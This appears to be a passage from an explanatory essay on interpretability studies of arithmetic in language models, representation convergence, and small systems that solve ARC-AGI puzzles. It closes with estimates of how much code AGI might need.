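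These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even answers is a rule of thumb in one account and a wave that repeats every 2 in the other. Someone examining Nanda's network one neuron at a time could also call it a bag of rules, because each neuron only narrows down the answer. The rules form a general method because together they cover every case. The language models fall short of that standard. On sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J was right 80.5 per cent of the time and the newer Llama 98 per cent. Nikankin and colleagues traced many errors to rules that should have applied to a problem but responded weakly or not at all.

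Another test of generality is whether a model uses the same mechanism for problems that look different. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model added 6 and 8 to get 14, then converted 14 to February, rather than using a separate method for the 12-month cycle. When the researchers copied the model's internal state from the month question into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14.

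In a language model trained on general text, the same 28 neurons, 0.2 per cent of one layer, did the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86. This is the best evidence so far that such a model can develop one mechanism and use it for several subjects.

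The conversion back to months worked less well. In 63 per cent of the tests where the model gave a wrong month, it had still computed the correct sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the conversion works, and they looked at only one model. The adding mechanism is also made up of parts, clusters of neurons that track the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that each of these computations is ambiguous by itself, so the label "addition circuit" suggests more unity than the model has.

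### What Claude reuses

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Because a single neuron often has several unrelated functions, they built a substitute model from 30 million "features", many of which represent something recognisable, such as Texas or a sum that ends in 5. They traced how the features affected one another, then checked their findings by altering the corresponding activity in the original model.

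Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate within five of the answer is enough to pick out 95. When researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from human explanations, separately from learning how to add.

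The feature for 6 + 9 was active in text that doesn't look like addition. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped to predict that an observation starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In a list of references, it helped to date volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* to 1995 (36 plus 1959, the year before the first volume). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

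Each of these parts is as narrow as an entry in a child's addition table. But that table has only 55 entries if order doesn't matter, and a child can use it to add numbers of any size, so a model with narrow parts can still have general abilities. Claude also shares parts across languages. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used mostly the same features to find the meaning and separate ones to choose the language. A smaller model shared fewer features between languages, which is some evidence that larger models become more general and don't just gain more separate rules.

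### What the tools can miss or impose

Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from those successes. Tidy mechanisms are easier to recognise than untidy ones, so the examples may make Claude look more orderly than it is. Nikankin and colleagues' method may have the opposite bias. They defined the kinds of rule in advance and looked for them one neuron at a time, which could make a general method spread over many neurons look like many separate rules.

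A wave in a model's number representations doesn't show that the model has learned anything it can use. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and also in a plain count of how often each number appears in text. An LSTM had a stronger wave at 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, yet a simple classifier could read a number's last digit well from the transformer's representation and no better than by guessing from the LSTM's. Fu and colleagues criticise Nanda's paper on this point, but that paper also reported what happened when the researchers removed the waves, which is much better evidence.

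Even experiments that alter a network may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on tasks such as "exclusive or", where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. A network could compute this as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". In one network with two inner layers of three neurons each, they found 85 sub-networks that each did the whole task perfectly. These sub-networks had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, and most of these explanations contradicted one another.

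Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer valid explanations, which is encouraging for language models, but larger networks had far more. If full-size language models also have many valid explanations, "one general method" and "many rules" could both pass the usual tests for the same model. Both could also be true of it. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that rules of thumb and exact calculation may coexist in one model.

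A model's errors can suggest whether it uses one method or several, even without an examination of its internals. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a formula for how accuracy falls as the numbers in a sum get longer. The formula fitted Google's Gemini Flash and a DeepSeek model but failed for the larger Gemini Pro, whose errors followed no regular pattern. It did fit Gemini Pro when the prompt forced the model to work digit by digit. The researchers suspect that Gemini Pro uses different methods for different lengths, though they didn't examine its internals.

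### Skills in discrete units

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud and colleagues, 2023) proposes that everything a network learns comes in separate units, called quanta. A quantum may be a fact, a skill or a small mechanism. In this theory, networks learn the most useful quanta first, and the rest are needed less and less often, following a power law.

Suppose the share of predictions that need the nth quantum is proportional to 1/n². A model with the first ten quanta would lack the one it needs for about 6 per cent of predictions, and a model with the first hundred for about 0.6 per cent. The average error would then fall smoothly as models grow, as it does in practice, even if a model acquires each quantum suddenly.

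This theory resembles a mathematical version of the many-parts view. Michaud and colleagues write that, if it is right, understanding a network amounts to listing its quanta, and they drew up a long list for a small language model. But the theory doesn't limit how general a quantum can be. The adding mechanism in Llama might count as one, and so might the date of a minor battle. Both sides of the dispute could accept a list that has a few general methods, used constantly, followed by millions of facts.

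The evidence for separate units is mixed. Michaud and colleagues themselves say that a smooth underlying process might explain smooth improvement more simply. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the discrete units but reports that the original theory usually underestimates how quickly error falls with longer training. It proposes alternatives, including one in which skills are learned one after another, like falling dominoes. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes more recent work that supports sudden learning. Researchers who split a language model's average error by type of example found sudden improvements that the average had hidden. Others found that models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, so the units may depend on one another more than a plain list suggests.

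### Shared or fractured representations

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as image models and text models get larger, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar. If an image model places a photo of a beach close to one of a harbour, a text model tends to place their captions close together too. They propose that all these models are approaching one statistical model of reality, an idea they named after Plato's ideal forms. If each model were an arbitrary collection of tricks, models trained separately should instead represent the world differently.

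How much models agree depends on how agreement is measured. Large models with many layers have more chances to match by accident. Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models still agreed more about which items are each other's nearest neighbours, but the trend towards agreement about the overall arrangement mostly disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a real trend because of how it handles the choice of the best-matching layers. They consider agreement about the overall arrangement still an open question.

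Some of the similarity comes from the design the models share. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 means identical, models with random parameters scored 0.864 for similarity and trained models only 0.612. The trained models were similar mainly in how they represented their input, and much less in how they reasoned towards an answer. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) still calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", though it says nobody agrees on what the models converge to.

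Convergence between models would show that their contents aren't arbitrary, but not that they are simple. Two accurate street maps of Paris agree with each other, though neither can be described briefly. Convergence would also be weak evidence of how tidily a model organises what it knows.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the model has learned one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if those pieces interfere with things that should be independent of them. They compared two kinds of network that draw the same picture, such as a skull. One kind had evolved on a website where visitors chose which pictures to breed from, and the other had learned to copy the picture by ordinary training. In the evolved network,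 changing a single parameter could open and close the skull's mouth, while similar changes to the trained network mostly distorted the picture.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that performance tests largely miss such faults when the test cases resemble the training data. A fractured model might do well on every benchmark but fail when a problem requires it to change one thing without changing the rest.

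A network that draws a single picture is weak evidence about language models, however, because its task gives it no reason to use one part for two purposes. A language model's training text includes addition in dates, prices and timetables, and the 28 neurons in Llama suggest that this variety can produce one mechanism instead of many fragments. Kumar and colleagues' worry is more plausible for skills that seldom appear in the training text, because there are too few examples for the model to connect the pieces.

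## How small a reasoning program can be: the ARC puzzles

A language model stores its methods and its facts in the same parameters, so its size is a poor guide to how large a reasoning program must be. A model that only had to reason, and could look up facts, might be far smaller. To find out how small, researchers need problems that require reasoning but almost no knowledge. The best-known collection of such problems is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019.

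### Colouring the boxes

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colours. The solver gets two attempts, and every cell must be right.

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, discuss a puzzle they call "Color the Boxes". The first grid of each pair is black, except for light-blue lines that divide it into nine boxes. The second grid keeps the lines and colours the boxes like this:

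| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | black | red | black |
| Middle | yellow | magenta | green |
| Bottom | black | blue | black |

The lines are in different places each time, so the solver can't copy the colours cell by cell. It has to see the boxes as objects and notice where each one lies. ARC assumes this kind of "core knowledge", which covers objects, simple geometry, counting, and the idea that some things pursue goals. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that children usually have this knowledge before the age of four. Cosmides and Tooby have a much longer list in mind.

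Chollet designed ARC around a definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Great skill at one task doesn't prove intelligence, because it may come from built-in knowledge or extensive practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge, the one that learns a game in ten tries is more intelligent than the one that needs a million. AlphaGo Zero does poorly by this standard despite its simple learning program, because it needed millions of games.

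Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, likes Chollet's idea but shows that part of the mathematics fails. Chollet measures how far a task goes beyond a system's training by dividing one description length by another. Changing the programming language can add the same large constant to both lengths. If they are 1 and 100 bits, the ratio is 0.01, but adding a million bits to each raises it to 0.9999. The task's measured difficulty would go from almost zero to nearly the maximum, though the task is the same. Gurevich thinks this hardly matters, because Chollet's approach doesn't really depend on the formulas.

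### CompressARC learns from one puzzle

Liao and Gu's program, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters and learns only from the puzzle it is trying to solve. The parameters start out random for each new puzzle. Like Solomonoff induction, the method assumes that the shortest description of the data gives the best predictions:

1. The program draws random numbers, and the network turns them into a probability for each colour in every cell of every grid, including the missing one.
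2. The program adds up two lengths in bits. One is the information about the puzzle that the random numbers have to carry. The other is the cost of correcting the network's errors in the known grids, where a colour with probability p costs −log₂ p.
3. It adjusts the parameters, and the distribution it draws the random numbers from, to make the total smaller.
4. After 2,000 rounds, or about 20 minutes on one graphics card, it reads off the missing grid.

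On Color the Boxes, the network was drawing the light-blue lines after 50 rounds. After 350 it had the right colours in the side boxes but not yet reliably in the centre, and by 1,500 it rarely made a mistake. Liao and Gu then found that the random numbers encoded the positions of the lines and a table matching directions to colours, which is similar to how a person might state the rule.

The total in step 2 treats the network's own parameters as taking a constant number of bits. At 16 bits each, they would take 1.2 million bits, while listing even the largest grid cell by cell takes only about 3,000. CompressARC is therefore based on the idea of the shortest program but doesn't come close to finding that program.

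CompressARC solved 20 per cent of ARC's public evaluation puzzles. A standard image network that also trained only on the target puzzle solved 0.75 per cent. Much of the difference probably comes from careful design. Liao and Gu built a network that treats a rotated, reflected or recoloured puzzle like the original, and gave it operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell. They also used ARC's training puzzles to improve this design. So CompressARC does rely on prior knowledge of the puzzles, which Liao and Gu built into the network's structure.

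### The Tiny Recursive Model

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) introduced in *Less is More*, has 7 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as the language model DeepSeek R1. It trained on ARC's public puzzles and 160 from a similar collection, with about a thousand altered copies of each. The training data included the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not the answers. TRM works like this:

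1. It keeps the question, its current answer and a set of working notes, all as lists of numbers.
2. A network with two layers revises the notes six times, then the answer once.
3. It repeats step 2 three times, which has the effect of a network with 42 layers.
4. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one and adjusts the parameters. It then starts again from the latest answer and notes, up to 16 times.
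5. For a test puzzle, TRM answers up to a thousand altered copies and submits the most common results.

The table compares both small systems with large language models from 2025. ARC-AGI-2, also from 2025, is a harder set of puzzles, though at least two untrained people solved each one.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
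| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not public | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Grok 4 in a system built for ARC | 1.7 trillion | 79.6% | 29.4% |

The scores aren't strictly comparable, because some come from public puzzles and others from hidden ones. The small systems' advantage over some language models didn't last. By the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 31 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, and 54 per cent with a program that made it check and revise its answers.

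Making TRM larger didn't help. Trained on only 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles, it solved 87.4 per cent of the test puzzles with two layers and 79.5 per cent with four. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that a larger network memorises too much when data are scarce, but has no theory of why recursion works so well.

### Which ingredients did the work

TRM is a simplified version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters. HRM's designers said the brain had inspired its two linked networks, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details. The organisation that runs the ARC competitions tested this explanation in 2025. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM solved 32 per cent of a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with the 41 per cent its designers had reported on public ones. The team then removed or replaced one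 ingredient at a time:

- **The two linked networks** mattered little. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 percentage points, without any tuning.
- **Repeated revision** mattered a lot. Allowing one revision of the answer added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from revising during training.
- **Altered copies** of the puzzles were essential, but 30 per puzzle did almost as well as a thousand.
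- **Other puzzles** helped only somewhat. When HRM trained on the evaluation puzzles alone, it still solved 31 per cent.

A later result also suggests that the special architecture isn't necessary. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small, fairly ordinary transformer that matched TRM after 90 minutes of training on one graphics card.

The ARC Prize team also found that HRM isn't given a puzzle's examples when it answers. It receives only the new grid and the puzzle's identification number. During training, it learned a list of numbers for each identification number, and that list determines how it changes the grid. HRM therefore can't attempt any puzzle that wasn't in its training data.

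TRM also uses such lists, so McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, gives its size as 7 million parameters "plus task embeddings". Each altered copy of a puzzle has its own embedding of 512 numbers, so 960 puzzles with a thousand copies each would need about 490 million numbers, or 70 times the advertised 7 million.

Solving a new puzzle requires running the training procedure again, so neither trained model is itself a small general reasoner. The results are still good evidence that a short learning program can find an unfamiliar rule from two or three examples. CompressARC is the clearest case because it learns nothing from other puzzles.

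### Large models lead on the later versions

Much larger systems now hold the top scores. In 2025 the winner of the ARC Prize competition solved 24 per cent of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, solved 91.25 per cent. Small systems have improved too. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard.

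ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the grids with simple video games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. At first every leading model scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 per cent under the standard test conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent under the same conditions and 100 per cent with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

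Other developers have made large gains by changing the software around a model. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30 to 100 per cent by placing it in a fuller system for managing long tasks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a simpler change that let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it grew too long.

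*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top entries, which uses an open language model with 176 billion parameters. For the grid puzzles, several copies of the model write and test programs, and another step checks and revises their answers. For the games, the model tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful bits of code. The system scored 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Frieder concludes that no single component was responsible for these scores.

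Several of Frieder's components are weak evidence for the many-parts view, because they serve only to fit a huge model onto the competition's limited hardware. Some store many of the model's parameters in three bits each, for example, and others move data out of the graphics card's memory. A bigger computer would make them unnecessary. The files of notes are better evidence that reasoning needs additional parts, though a record of past attempts is a very general part and takes little code.

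The success of large models also leaves open whether reasoning can work without much knowledge. Chollet and colleagues argue that AI systems still reason well only where their training covers the subject. They noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct names for ARC's colours, although the test gave it only numbers and never mentioned ARC, so it had evidently seen a lot of ARC data. They say that human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in the same way, and that separating the two will take new ideas.

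The contrast with humans is probably overstated. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, most people choose the wrong cards to turn over when they test a rule about letters and numbers, but most choose correctly when a rule with the same logic is about who may drink alcohol. People can reason about unfamiliar things, but familiarity helps them a great deal too.

### One kind of puzzle

A program can be small because its designers have fitted it to a narrow job. CompressARC can't read a sentence, and its network assumes that the world consists of coloured grids. Even among grid puzzles, TRM needed different designs:

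| TRM design | Hard Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With attention | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% |
| Without attention | 87.4% | 0% | 29.6% |

The version with attention did learn all three kinds of puzzle, but it needed separate training for each. AlphaZero was general in the same limited way, on a much larger scale.

This objection is correct about AGI. The ARC puzzles are designed not to require specialised knowledge, so solving them can't show how much knowledge a doctor or a plumber needs. But the small systems undermine the narrower claim that abstract reasoning from a few examples requires billions of parameters and training on most of the internet. Although they fail at most of the harder puzzles, they solve too many varied ones for that claim to be true.

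### Guesses about the length of the code

Several researchers have guessed how long the code for AGI would be. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (2015), Nielsen doubted that a thousand-line program would be enough, or that any "really easily-described neural network" would be. The transformer makes the second doubt harder to defend, because it can be described in a few steps, unless the description has to include its parameters.

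John Carmack, the programmer behind the games Doom and Quake, said in a 2022 interview with Lex Fridman that AGI would probably take tens of thousands of lines of code, which one person could conceivably write. Chollet has since guessed that it would take fewer than 10,000 lines, and thinks that someone who knew the right ideas could have built AGI in the 1980s.

These guesses are less daring than they sound, because the code for the chatbot nanochat is already about 8,300 lines long. They add the claim that the missing ideas are also short, which nobody can check before finding them.

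In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who wrote nanochat, predicted a "cognitive core", a trained model with a few billion parameters. It would lack most of the encyclopaedic knowledge of larger models but could still think, use tools and look up facts as needed. Later that year he suggested that even a billion parameters might eventually be enough. That would be tiny beside today's leading models, but at 16 bits per parameter it is 16 billion bits, about 6,000 times the length of nanochat's code and far more than anyone could write by hand.

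Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, expects the first AGI to be messy. In *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*, a mid-2025 episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, the interviewer suggested that the first AGI would use the simplest available method. Goertzel replied that inventors usually cobble something together from what they have, and the elegant version comes later. The first proof of a theorem is often ugly too, and mathematicians may take decades to find a simple one.

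Goertzel thinks that "much of the complexity in modern AI is working around resource limitations". With a big enough computer, a very simple program could search through other programs for the best action, as AIXI does in theory. Real computers have several kinds of processor and memory, each with its own limits, and efficient software has to adapt to all of them. Goertzel adds that a short script for training a network looks simple only because other people have written the complicated code that runs the chips. Carmack and Goertzel could both be right if the tens of thousands of lines in Carmack's estimate rely on millions that others have already written.
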